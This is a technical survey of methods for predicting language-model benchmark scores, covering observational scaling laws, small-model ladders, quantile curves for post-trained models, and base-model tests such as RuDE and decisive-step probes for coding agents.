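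On BIG-Bench Hard, capability factors had a smaller advantage over training compute, which also gave reasonable predictions, possibly because averaging over many puzzles reduces noise. Compute's predictions were most clearly wrong for the Phi models, which were trained on text written by other models.

These predictions use base models' scores, but only to estimate the same models' accuracy with a different prompt. Ruan and colleagues leave fine-tuning to future work.

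### How many models a new curve needs

A researcher with a new benchmark or prompting technique has to run it on enough models to fit the curve. To reduce that cost, Ruan and colleagues choose a small subset with a standard criterion from the design of experiments, called *V-optimality*. If S is the table of factor scores for all models and S_M the same table for the chosen subset, they minimize

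Tr(SᵀS · (S_MᵀS_M)⁻¹),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a linear regression, this is proportional to the expected prediction error over all the models. With a single factor and no intercept, it reduces to the sum of squared scores over all models divided by the same sum over the chosen ones. Suppose five models have scores of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Choosing the models at −2 and 2 gives 10/8 = 1.25, while choosing those at −1 and 1 gives 10/2 = 5, so the expected error is four times as large. The criterion favours models that are far apart, and with several factors it also favours specialists. It needs only the factor scores, so the researcher can choose the models before running anything new.

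Ruan and colleagues kept or dropped whole model families, so there were few enough combinations to try them all. Their eight-model list has three sizes of Llama-2, two Phi models, two MPT models and Mixtral. The 12-model list keeps Llama-2, drops the other families, and adds Llama-3, DeepSeek-Coder and Falcon. On the GSM8K task, 12 well-chosen models predicted about as well as all 47, and the curves changed little once there were more than eight. Models picked at random did much worse, even when there were 20.

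The lists date from 2024, so a researcher studying current models would have to run the selection again. The savings also apply only to fitting the curve. A curve fitted to eight models provides little evidence of how far a new kind of model might depart from it.

### Forecasting agents from release dates

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), at the training programme MATS and the safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted to forecast the benchmark scores of models that nobody had built yet. They needed inputs available in advance, so they used either training compute or release date. They focused on frontier models, meaning those that beat every model released earlier or trained with less compute.

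They compared six methods. Two use a sigmoid to predict the benchmark score directly from compute or date. The other four first predict a measure of general ability with a straight line, then use a sigmoid to predict the benchmark score from that measure. The measure is either the first principal component or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. A model's Elo rating rises when its answer is picked, especially against a highly rated opponent.

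Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models, in percentage points.

| Method | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
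|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through first component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date works better than compute in both two-step methods. It may reflect improvements in data, algorithms and post-training that pretraining compute doesn't capture. The differences are uncertain, though, because each group contained few frontier models and some test periods lasted only about two months.

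The researchers also tested the second step by itself, using all models and leaving the target benchmark out of the PCA. The error was 6.8 points when predicting from the first component, 8.0 from Elo and 10.2 from compute. This test used newer benchmarks and only one factor, and its results support Ruan and colleagues' finding that factors predict better than compute.

For their forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo from release date and then benchmark score from Elo, because developers often keep compute secret and many frontier models lack some of the scores that PCA needs. They forecast scores on three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified; Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions; and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems from the evaluation organisation METR. On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a human expert scores 1.

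A model's score depends heavily on the software around it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' own simple agent and 62% with the best public one. They therefore made a "low-elicitation" forecast from 17 models running in their simple agent, and a "high-elicitation" forecast that also used the best published results. For RE-Bench they had only METR's results, which were obtained with little effort to improve the models' performance.

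Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the best scores models had reached by the end of 2025, along with the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people about a year earlier. Most respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI.

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast for January 2026 | High-elicitation forecast | Median human forecast | Best score by end of 2025 |
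|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high-elicitation forecasts were about as good as the human ones, too high by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and too low by 16 on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues had noticed that public agents beat their simple agent by much less on Cybench, and thought this was because few people had yet worked on it. A forecast fitted to results from that period reflects the same lack of effort. On RE-Bench, the human forecast was almost exactly right and the statistical one was much too low. The score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

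Testing the low-elicitation forecasts requires scores from models running in a simple agent. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports a run in which the benchmark's own team used one basic agent and the same instructions for every model. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, scored highest, at 76.8%, about 23 percentage points above the forecast.

The forecasts probably missed mainly because of the spread of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before acting. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves almost entirely to older models and warned that reasoning could make the forecasts too conservative. By 2025, much of what had required a specially designed agent in 2024 was built into the model itself.

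They also forecast when agents would reach particular scores. For the best agents, they expected 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% in April 2026, according to a comment in the LessWrong discussion *Claude Mythos system card preview*. For simple agents, they didn't expect 90% until January 2028, but by September 2026 Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with a basic agent. They expected expert level on RE-Bench around December 2026, a year later than it happened, but their interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033 and so ruled out very little.

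Some of the rise in SWE-bench Verified scores may not reflect real progress. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, with test problems or their solutions appearing in training data. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimates that 5 to 10% of the problems are faulty. If a model can pass most of these only by knowing the expected answer, a score of 97% suggests contamination. Contamination would make the low forecasts look less accurate than they were as forecasts of programming ability.

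Even the accurate forecasts here describe the best model in the field at a given date. They can't help a developer choose between two base models, and they don't separate the contributions of pretraining and post-training.

### What good post-training can reach

Zhang and colleagues (ICML 2026) return to pretraining compute as the input, but use it to estimate how high post-trained models can score. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimate a *quantile*, the score that 98% of post-trained models fall below.

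Public leaderboards are full of quick experiments, and an average would depend on how many there are. Suppose that 100 models come from base models with similar compute. Fifty are quick experiments that score 30%, and the other 50 were carefully post-trained and have scores spread evenly between 60% and 70%. The average is 47.5% and the 98th percentile is just under 70%. If hobbyists then upload another 100 quick experiments with the same score, the average falls to 39%, although the base models are no less capable. The 98th percentile stays above 69%. Zhang and colleagues avoid the best score because every model family has outliers.

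A developer planning a serious post-training effort will usually care more about the 70% than about the average. But by construction, only about one post-trained model in 50 exceeds that quantile, so it doesn't predict the result of any particular recipe. A developer with one attempt and an ordinary recipe should expect less.

#### How they fit the curve

The curve is a sigmoid with a floor and a ceiling:

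q(C) = y₀ + L · σ(a + b · log₁₀C), with b ≥ 0.

Zhang and colleagues fit this curve with the *pinball loss*, which penalizes errors unequally, because least squares would pull the curve towards the average. If u is a model's actual score minus the curve's value, the loss is 0.98 · u when the score lies above the curve and 0.02 · |u| when it lies below. The loss is therefore 49 times as large when the curve is 10 points too low as when it is 10 points too high. Raising the curve slightly reduces the loss by 0.98 times the increase for each model above it and adds 0.02 times the increase for each model below it, so the two effects balance when 2% of models are above. In practice, they use a slightly smoothed version of this loss, which is easier to optimize.

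They fitted the curves to thousands of models from public leaderboards. At 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, slightly more than Llama-2 70B used, they estimate scores of 83% on instruction following (IFEval), 70% on BIG-Bench Hard, 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on hard maths, 54% on MuSR (multi-step reasoning about stories) and 42% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

#### How stable the curves are

To test whether a curve stays valid, Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others covering the next three quarters, through March 2025. They fitted a curve to each period and tested it on the next one. Their main measure is *coverage error*, the share of new models below the curve minus the intended 98%. This error stayed within 2 percentage points on BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR. On hard maths, and to a lesser extent on IFEval,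 too many new models scored above the earliest curve.

However, coverage error barely penalizes a curve for being too high, because at most 100% of models can lie below it, which limits the error to 2 points. A flat line at 100% on every task would have a coverage error of 2.0 points, slightly better than the sigmoid's average of 2.2. The pinball loss does penalize curves that are too high. On new models, the sigmoid's average loss was 0.0049, compared with 0.0062 for the best flat line, so knowing the pretraining compute reduced the loss by about a fifth. The loss was also stable over time on the four tasks with low coverage error, which is better evidence of stability than the coverage figures.

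Each of these tests covers predictions only one quarter ahead. For a longer check, Zhang and colleagues evaluated about 2,400 more models released between April 2024 and March 2026, including newer families such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The old curves still lay above nearly all of the best scores, except on hard maths, where the boundary had risen mainly for models with a lot of pretraining compute.

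In a separate analysis by model size, the estimated 98th percentile score for 13-billion-parameter models rose from 3% to 94% on hard maths between the earliest and latest models in the data, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Training a model of that size on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, so the estimate of 54% for maths at that budget was probably far out of date by 2026. Knowledge seems to depend more on base-model size than maths does, and post-training has not removed the advantage of larger models.

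The newer models were also built on newer base models, often with better pretraining data, so post-training can't account for all of the rise in maths. Contamination could be a third cause. Zhang and colleagues looked for it in a competition maths exam from February 2025 by checking whether models released after the exam did better on it than their scores on an older maths test implied. These models did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15, with 90 models). This check can't detect contamination of the older test.

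Keeping the curves up to date requires more evaluations, but here too a well-chosen subset of models is enough. The researchers picked models that reduced the curve's uncertainty across the whole range of compute, while accounting for the fact that large models take more compute to run. About 20% of the full evaluation budget gave nearly the same curves, and 5% was enough for GPQA and MuSR.

#### Compute or base-model scores?

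Zhang and colleagues report that when base models are ordered by compute, their scores often fall from one model to the next, whereas the best scores after post-training rise steadily. They conclude that compute indicates a base model's potential more reliably than its accuracy before post-training does.

The comparison doesn't quite support this. The 98th percentile of a large group is naturally smoother than the scores of individual base models, so some of the contrast would appear even if post-training changed nothing. To find out whether compute or a base model's own scores are the better predictor, one would have to predict the post-trained scores of particular base models from each alone and from both together.

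Compute also can't distinguish between base models trained with the same amount of it. Qwen-72B and CodeLlama-70B have very different strengths, but because they used almost identical compute, Zhang and colleagues' curves give them the same ceiling on every task.

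## Model ladders: predicting a large model from small ones

A developer about to train a large model can make a more specific forecast by first training a series of small models on the same data. Researchers call this series a *model ladder* and each model in it a rung. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used 16 small models to predict the benchmark scores of two much larger ones.

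### Two fits in a chain

Their ladder has models with 190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each size on four amounts of data, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. The two targets were OLMo 2 models, from the generation before Olmo 3. One has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and the other has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion. The small models had the same architecture and data mix as the targets, and the forecasts were for the end of the main pretraining phase, before midtraining.

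The whole ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, just under 1% of the compute for the two targets combined. The extrapolation is long, since the targets used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the ladder's largest model.

Bhagia and colleagues didn't predict accuracy directly. They first predicted the *task loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes and averaged over the questions. For each task, they fitted the Chinchilla formula for parameters N and training tokens D to the 16 finished rungs:

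L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

They then fitted a sigmoid that converts task loss into accuracy:

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b.

Here a is negative, so accuracy falls as loss rises. L₀ is the loss at the curve's midpoint, and k sets the curve's steepness. The method forecasts accuracy by putting the target model's N and D into the loss formula, then putting the resulting loss into the accuracy formula.

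On PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical common sense, the fitted formulas were

L = 405.66/N^0.40 + 10.16/D^0.15 + 0.72

accuracy = 1.00 − 0.46 / (1 + e^(−5.03(L − 0.96))).

For the 7B target, the loss is 0.047 + 0.131 + 0.72, or about 0.898, and the predicted accuracy is 80.6%. The same formulas give these values along the way:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Fitted loss | Fitted accuracy |
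|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest rung | 190 million | 3.8 billion | 1.29 | 61% |
| Largest rung | 1.3 billion | 256 billion | 1.01 | 74% |
| 7B target | 6.9 billion | 3.95 trillion | 0.90 | 81% |

The forecast missed the target's real score by 0.8 points, or 1.0%, but it came that close partly by luck. The loss fit was off by 2.0%, and the accuracy fit was off by 2.3% even when given the target's true loss, so the two errors must have partly cancelled.

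One reason for using two fits is that loss keeps improving smoothly in small models whose accuracy has barely moved. Another is that the accuracy fit can use more data. The loss fit uses only the 16 finished rungs, but the accuracy fit can also use model checkpoints saved during training, because these fall on roughly the same curve, which brings the total to about 1,400 points. Predicting accuracy from N and D in a single formula meant estimating seven coefficients from 16 points, and the average error exceeded 30 percentage points.

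### Errors on each task

The table gives the error of the complete forecast in percentage points. The last column gives the standard deviation of a 1.3B rung's task loss over its last ten checkpoints.

| Task | Error, 7B | Error, 13B | Fluctuation in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0026 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0019 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.0024 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.0007 |
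| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 | 0.0056 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.7 | 0.0047 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 | 0.0045 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.0037 |

The average error was 3.8 points for the 7B model and 4.2 for the 13B model. The four tasks with the smallest fluctuations are also the four with the smallest errors. Bhagia and colleagues therefore recommend measuring fluctuation on the largest model in the ladder before trusting a forecast.

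The statistical evidence for this rule is weaker than it looks. Across the eight tasks in the table plus BoolQ and Winogrande, fluctuation in loss had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the accuracy fit. That correlation falls to about 0.33 without Winogrande, which had by far the largest values of both. The correlation between fluctuation in loss and the error of the complete forecast is only about 0.32, even with Winogrande included. BoolQ's loss fluctuated more than that of any task in the table, yet its complete forecast was off by only 1.8%.

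Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, used the same ladder to predict the 13B model's performance on 30 tasks and found a correlation of 0.65 between fluctuation and prediction error. But they measured fluctuation in the 13B model itself, which a developer couldn't do before training it.

Bhagia and colleagues also tried the ladder on OLMo 2 32B, which took more than 200 times as much compute to train as the whole ladder. Errors were generally larger, but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa. Shrinking the ladder increased the error more. When the ladder used 0.1% of the 7B target's compute instead of 3.2%, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. For a fixed compute budget, making the ladder's models larger helped more than training them longer.

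### Where the loss fit goes wrong

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the fitted curve matches the rungs but flattens too early beyond them. The part of the predicted loss that depends on model size falls from about 0.045 at the largest rung to 0.012 at 7 billion parameters, so the formula predicts almost no improvement from further growth. The real models kept improving. The loss forecasts were 7% and 9% too high, and the accuracy forecasts were more than 10 points too low.

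Small rungs can also be misleading if developers choose poor training settings. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, varying how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. No scaling law was visible with 4 or 16 combinations. One was visible but imprecise with 64, and it was accurate only with 256. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings. The share of random settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Bhagia and colleagues extrapolated their settings from the 7B model's instead of searching for the best ones, so it probably helped that their smallest rung is larger than any of these models.

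### Where loss is a poor guide to accuracy

In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) plotted open models' average loss on text from MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard against their accuracy, and found that models with similar losses could have quite different accuracy. They attribute this to the average counting every token equally. For example, it gives "6" and "windows" the same weight in "Each house has 3 * 2 = 6 windows", although only "6" requires arithmetic to predict.

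To fix this, they give each token its own weight. A small scoring layer on top of a language model sets the weights, and a sigmoid converts the weighted loss into accuracy. They alternate between fitting the sigmoid and adjusting the weights until the predictions stop improving. They fitted the method to the smaller models in several open families and tested it on larger ones. The typical error, calculated from their mean squared errors, was about 4 points on MMLU and 8 on the maths test GSM8K. The method still needs informative small models, because the weights have to be learned from models whose accuracy is already known.

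Task loss is more selective than an average over ordinary text because it counts only the correct answer. But it leaves out the wrong answers, and a model gets a question right only if the correct answer has a lower loss than the others. Bhagia and colleagues tried a loss that includes the wrong answers. It tracked accuracy better, but its values fell in a very narrow range. On PIQA, a drop from 0.69 to 0.65 corresponds to a rise in accuracy from chance to 83%, so tiny errors in the predicted loss led to large errors in the predicted accuracy. On MMLU, using this loss instead of task loss raised the prediction error for the 7B model from 0.6 points to 9.0.

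Surprisingly, general loss on ordinary web text gave a lower average error than task loss, about 2 points for the 7B model and a little over 3 for the 13B. It was much better on ARC-Challenge but worse on HellaSwag and MMLU, which have the most questions and so give the most reliable comparison. The models in a ladder are all trained on the same mix of data, so the relationship between general loss and particular abilities is less likely to change from one model to the next. Average loss is a much worse guide when comparing models trained on different data, so this result doesn't contradict Ge and colleagues.

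In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed models that another group had trained on different collections of text. Which collection appeared better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, depended on whether they measured loss on web text or on program code.

### Tasks without a usable trend

The same paper also checked how often accuracy follows a simple curve. On 18 of 46 tasks (39%), accuracy improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend. The pattern for a given task also depended on the experiment. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA followed a clean curve in one group's models but rose and fell in another's, partly because the groups used different numbers of answer choices.

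Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if accuracy was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so a sudden S-shaped rise counted as a failure. Their 39% is therefore not a success rate for ladders, because Bhagia and colleagues' sigmoid can follow such a rise if some of the ladder's small models have reached it.

Small models often can't yet do the task being predicted. For example, they can't do ordinary multiple choice, in which the model sees all the options and replies with a letter, so Bhagia and colleagues scored each answer by its loss instead. In the ordinary format, even the 7B target stayed at chance for about the first 70,000 of its 928,000 training steps, then improved rapidly on every task at once. To forecast its final MMLU score in this format, the researchers had to use checkpoints from the target's own training. The forecast was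 off by only 0.3 points, but it required training the target about halfway.

Heineman and colleagues avoid scores near chance by predicting the loss on correct answers instead of accuracy. This lowered the relative error on 22 of 30 benchmarks, including a drop from 39% to 6% on GSM8K. However, a developer who wants to know how many maths problems the model will solve still has to convert the loss into accuracy. Averaging each rung's last few checkpoints is simpler and reduced the error in predicted loss on 20 of the 30 benchmarks.

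*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) groups test questions whose pass rates rise in a similar way as models grow, because easy and hard questions improve at different model sizes and no single curve fits them all. It measures these pass rates by sampling 100 answers to each question from every small model. The method still has no trend to extrapolate for questions that every small model always fails.

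### One step or two?

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, argue that the intermediate loss does more harm than good, because errors in predicting it carry over into the accuracy forecast. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters. With the ratio of tokens to parameters held fixed, they predicted accuracy Q directly from compute C:

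−log(Q) = A/C^α.

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores 0. In their comparison, the direct formula had an average relative error of 2.0%, while two versions of the two-step method had errors of 6.4% and 6.7%. Across 12 benchmarks, they report an average error of 4.7% for the direct formula, with the largest errors on GSM8K (10%) and the programming test LBPP (13%).

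Differences between the two experiments may explain why Apple's direct formula worked while Bhagia and colleagues' single formula failed. The Apple formula has two coefficients per task instead of seven. The Apple researchers also left out models that scored less than 5 points above chance, and they extrapolated to at most 6.7 times the compute used in the fit. Their results support a simple direct formula for short extrapolations, but they don't show that it would beat the two-step method at 80 or 200 times the compute.

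### Ladders and observational laws

Developers can use a ladder to forecast a model before it exists, whereas Ruan and colleagues' observational law requires the new model's own scores on standard benchmarks. But the forecast applies only to models built the same way as those in the ladder. Ge and colleagues trained two series of models on the same text sources in different proportions, and the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and BIG-Bench Hard at equal compute. A developer comparing five data mixes would therefore need five ladders.

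The main advantage of a ladder is that researchers control what varies between models. If two ladders differ only in their data, the data explains any consistent difference between them. Published model families differ in data, architecture and training settings, so an observational law can show that two abilities rise together but not which of these differences raised them. However, an observational law covers more families, and a relationship that holds across 20 of them is less likely to be specific to one developer's methods.

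An observational law also needs far less compute than a ladder. Bhagia and colleagues' ladder used about a sixteenth of the compute used to train Llama-2 7B, which is little for a company planning a much larger model but a lot for an outside researcher who wants one forecast. *Sloth* is a compromise that takes its slopes from other families and needs just one small model from the new family. Bhagia and colleagues argue that pooling families makes the forecasts less accurate for any particular family.

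### Carrying a ladder through post-training

All the ladders above cover only base models. To forecast a post-trained model, a developer would have to give every model in the ladder the same post-training as the target and fit the curves to the resulting scores. Researchers have built such a ladder from Qwen models to measure dispositions, but the studies covered here concern capabilities. The smaller models must also be strong enough to learn from the post-training. In RL, a model earns no reward on problems it never solves, so a weak model may show no improvement even if the same training would greatly help the target.

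Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, studied how to divide training compute between model size and data when users will sample many answers to each question. They fine-tuned 106 models, with 5 to 901 million parameters, in the same way on three question-answering tasks. Before fine-tuning, the best choice was a small model trained on far more data than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. This result held after fine-tuning but was weaker, which the researchers link to earlier evidence that models trained on so much data are harder to fine-tune. A ladder's rungs may therefore respond to post-training differently from the target if they were trained on fewer tokens per parameter, as in Bhagia and colleagues' ladder, where the rungs had at most 200 and the 7B target had about 570.

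*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) applied the same RL to Qwen2.5 models and then to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One type of curve fitted the Llama results with an R² above 0.99. But the Llama models were Instruct models, which Meta had already post-trained, so the results don't link a base model to its post-trained version. A high R² also shows only that the curve fits the models used to draw it. Krajewski and colleagues found that a two-step curve could fit the smaller models better than a direct one and still predict larger models less accurately.

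The most complete ladder of this kind plays chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They then fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and used RL to reward fully solved puzzles. Chess made it affordable to repeat the whole process, and they ran RL on 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length, using four of the sizes. They summarize the results as

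score = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀C_RL − log₁₀C_ref).

Here L is the pretraining loss, T the number of pretraining tokens, C_RL the compute spent on RL and C_ref a fixed reference amount. The function f gives the expected score at C_ref, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

Pretraining loss predicted the ranking of the models' scores after RL almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL and 0.99 at 10²⁰. It predicted scores after fine-tuning alone less precisely. The gain per tenfold increase in RL compute also correlated with the logarithm of pretraining tokens, at 0.84. *No Second Run* had found that models improve at different rates during post-training, and in chess part of that difference could be predicted from the base model.

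These are the clearest results so far for predicting post-trained capability from a base-model measurement under a fixed recipe, but the conditions were favourable. The models only played chess, with a vocabulary of 81 tokens, and the researchers fitted the formula only to puzzles of intermediate difficulty. The scores in the correlations were taken from a line fitted to each run rather than measured directly. That line is only a local approximation, because gains shrink as a model approaches a perfect score.

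Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 1B language model trained on mathematical text. They took 14 checkpoints from between 10 and 200 billion tokens of pretraining and gave each the same fine-tuning and RL. Lower pretraining loss again went with higher scores after RL. But all 14 checkpoints came from a single run, so the number of tokens, or anything else that changes steadily during training, would have put them in much the same order. In chess, the researchers tested the formula on runs left out of the fit. It predicted them well when given their pretraining loss, but those runs were within the range of the others. They only simulated the results for larger models, so the long extrapolation that Bhagia and colleagues tested on base models remains untested after RL.

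## Base-model tests designed to predict post-trained performance

A developer choosing among finished base models can test each one directly instead of using a ladder. Researchers have checked how well such tests predict performance after post-training, using public pairs of a base model and the post-trained version that its developer released. The accuracy of the predictions depends heavily on which test is used.

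### Where ordinary benchmarks fail

Yu and colleagues collected ten pairs and compared the base models' scores on ordinary programming benchmarks with the post-trained models' scores on SWE-bench Verified.

| Benchmark taken by the base model | Task | Rank correlation with post-trained SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| RepoBench XFirst | Completing code that depends on other files | 0.830 |
| CRUXEval-O | Predicting a program's output | 0.758 |
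| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | 0.455 |
| CRUXEval-I | Finding an input that gives a certain output | 0.394 |
| MBPP | Writing short functions | 0.091 |
| HumanEval | Writing short functions | −0.394 |

HumanEval had the largest weight in the equation Ruan and colleagues fitted to predict AgentBench performance, but all the scores they used came from post-trained models. Among these ten base models, the ones that did better on HumanEval tended to be slightly worse agents after post-training.

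The content of a test probably matters more than how widely its scores are spread. RepoBench, the best predictor in the table, tests whether a model can keep track of how a program's files depend on each other, which is necessary for fixing a bug in a large program. HumanEval doesn't test this. Yu and colleagues suggest that the weaker predictors predict less well because their scores are too bunched together to separate the models. On MBPP the base models range only from 67% to 86%, while the post-trained models range from 39% to 81% on SWE-bench Verified. But RepoBench scores have an even narrower range, from 73% to 83%.

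Base models' scores on SWE-bench Verified itself predict post-trained performance no better. The only model that scored above zero, Qwen3.5-35B at 20.2%, ranked fourth of the six tested after post-training.

The problem also occurs in medicine. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* found that base models' accuracy on MMLU and similar multiple-choice tests correlated only weakly with their instruction-tuned versions' performance on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that graders score against detailed criteria. A multiple-choice test measures whether a model knows a fact, but a good answer on HealthBench may also have to include a warning or ask the patient for missing information.

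### RuDE: recognizing the better answer

The same paper proposes a test called RuDE (Rubric-based Discriminative Evaluation). It relies on the idea that a base model may recognize a good answer before it can write one on request.

Each question comes with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. In one question, a doctor asks about new guidelines for treating cardiac arrest, and one criterion is that the answer says vasopressin is no longer recommended as a substitute for epinephrine. Gemini 3 Pro writes an answer that meets every criterion, and GPT-4.1 checks it. Gemini then writes a second answer of about the same length that breaks a chosen number of criteria, for example by recommending vasopressin alone, and meets the rest. The two models get up to five rounds to correct each answer, and the researchers discard any that still fail. This produced 28,683 pairs of answers, covering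 medicine, law and finance, complex instructions, and creative writing.

A base model's score is the share of pairs in which it prefers the better answer:

S(θ, T) = E[ 1{ ℓ_θ(y⁺ | x) > ℓ_θ(y⁻ | x) } ].

Here x is the question, y⁺ the better answer, y⁻ the worse one, and ℓ_θ the log-probability that base model θ assigns to an answer. The indicator 1{·} equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, and E averages over the pairs for task T. If a model assigns the better answer a log-probability of −410 and the worse one −425, that pair counts as correct.

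The researchers argue from DPO that this should predict post-trained performance, because a base model that already ranks preferred answers above rejected ones needs to change less.

They tested RuDE on 16 base models and compared the results with the official post-trained versions' scores on the benchmark for each domain.

| Domain | Benchmark | Pearson r | Spearman ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex instructions | AdvancedIF | 0.91 | 0.84 |
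| Law and finance | PRBench | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Medicine | HealthBench | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Creative writing | WritingBench | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The correlation above 90% reported in the paper's abstract holds only for AdvancedIF. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, did slightly better there, at 0.93, but its correlation on HealthBench was only 0.04. The main argument for RuDE is that it gives some information in all four domains.

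It is less clear what RuDE measures. The model sees two worked examples and then has to choose between two answers, labelled A and B. Guessing or always picking the same letter would score about 50%, but Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41% on the easiest pairs, and Qwen3-8B scored only 21% on a set of hard finance questions. The weaker models were probably often failing to make a valid choice. If so, RuDE partly measures whether a base model can follow an answer format, which is the kind of problem it was designed to avoid.

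#### A test with reinforcement learning

The official post-trained models came from different recipes, so the researchers also ran a small experiment with a single recipe. They trained three base models on HealthBench for 200 RL steps with rubric-based rewards. On RuDE's medical pairs, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41%, Qwen3-4B 54% and Qwen2.5-14B 64%. The three models ranked in the same order after RL, with Qwen3-4B again ahead of the larger Qwen2.5-7B.

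This is encouraging because ranking by size alone would have put the 7B model ahead. But a random ranking of three models would be correct one time in six. Qwen3 is also newer than Qwen2.5, so a developer who preferred newer models would have made the same choice between those two.

#### The compliance category

One of RuDE's four categories of criteria is "compliance", which covers safety (including the refusal of harmful requests), keeping to a persona, and being useful to the user. The researchers report compliance scores for the base models but never compare them with the safety of the post-trained versions. The scores are also in doubt because one table gives an average of 52.0% and another 49.9%, and for most models the compliance figure in the first table appears as the overall score in the second.

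Even a reliable compliance score would measure only a capability, because preferring the safer of two answers shows that a base model can tell them apart. It would not directly measure the post-trained model's disposition to refuse harmful requests.

### Probing a coding agent at the decisive step

Yu and colleagues built their own tests around software tests, which give a firmer verdict than a rubric. They begin with successful runs by strong agents, such as GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, on real programming tasks. They then replay each run and check the code against the task's tests to find the *decisive step*, the first one at which the tests pass:

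T* = min{ T ∈ C : V(P≤T) = 1 }.

C is the set of steps that change the code, P≤T is the combined result of all changes up to step T, and V equals 1 when the tests pass. If an agent edits the code at steps 8, 13 and 17, and the tests fail after step 8 but pass after step 13, the decisive step is 13. The base model receives the first 12 steps as context, so it doesn't have to operate the agent software from the beginning.

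The researchers probe the base model at this point in three ways.

*Bits per byte* measures how likely the model considers the action that the strong agent took:

BPB = −(1/|B|) · Σ log₂ p(t_j | all earlier tokens).

The sum runs over the tokens t_j of the action, and |B| is the action's length in bytes. The calculation excludes the fixed formatting around each command. Dividing by bytes makes models comparable even if they split text into tokens differently. Lower scores are better. In one set of runs, Nemotron 3 Nano scored 0.149 and Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.092, which would come to about 75 and 46 bits for a 500-byte action.

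*Multiple choice* presents the successful action alongside three alternatives that other models wrote and that failed the tests. The base model can write up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it picks a letter. The researchers repeat each question with the options in four different orders and average the results.

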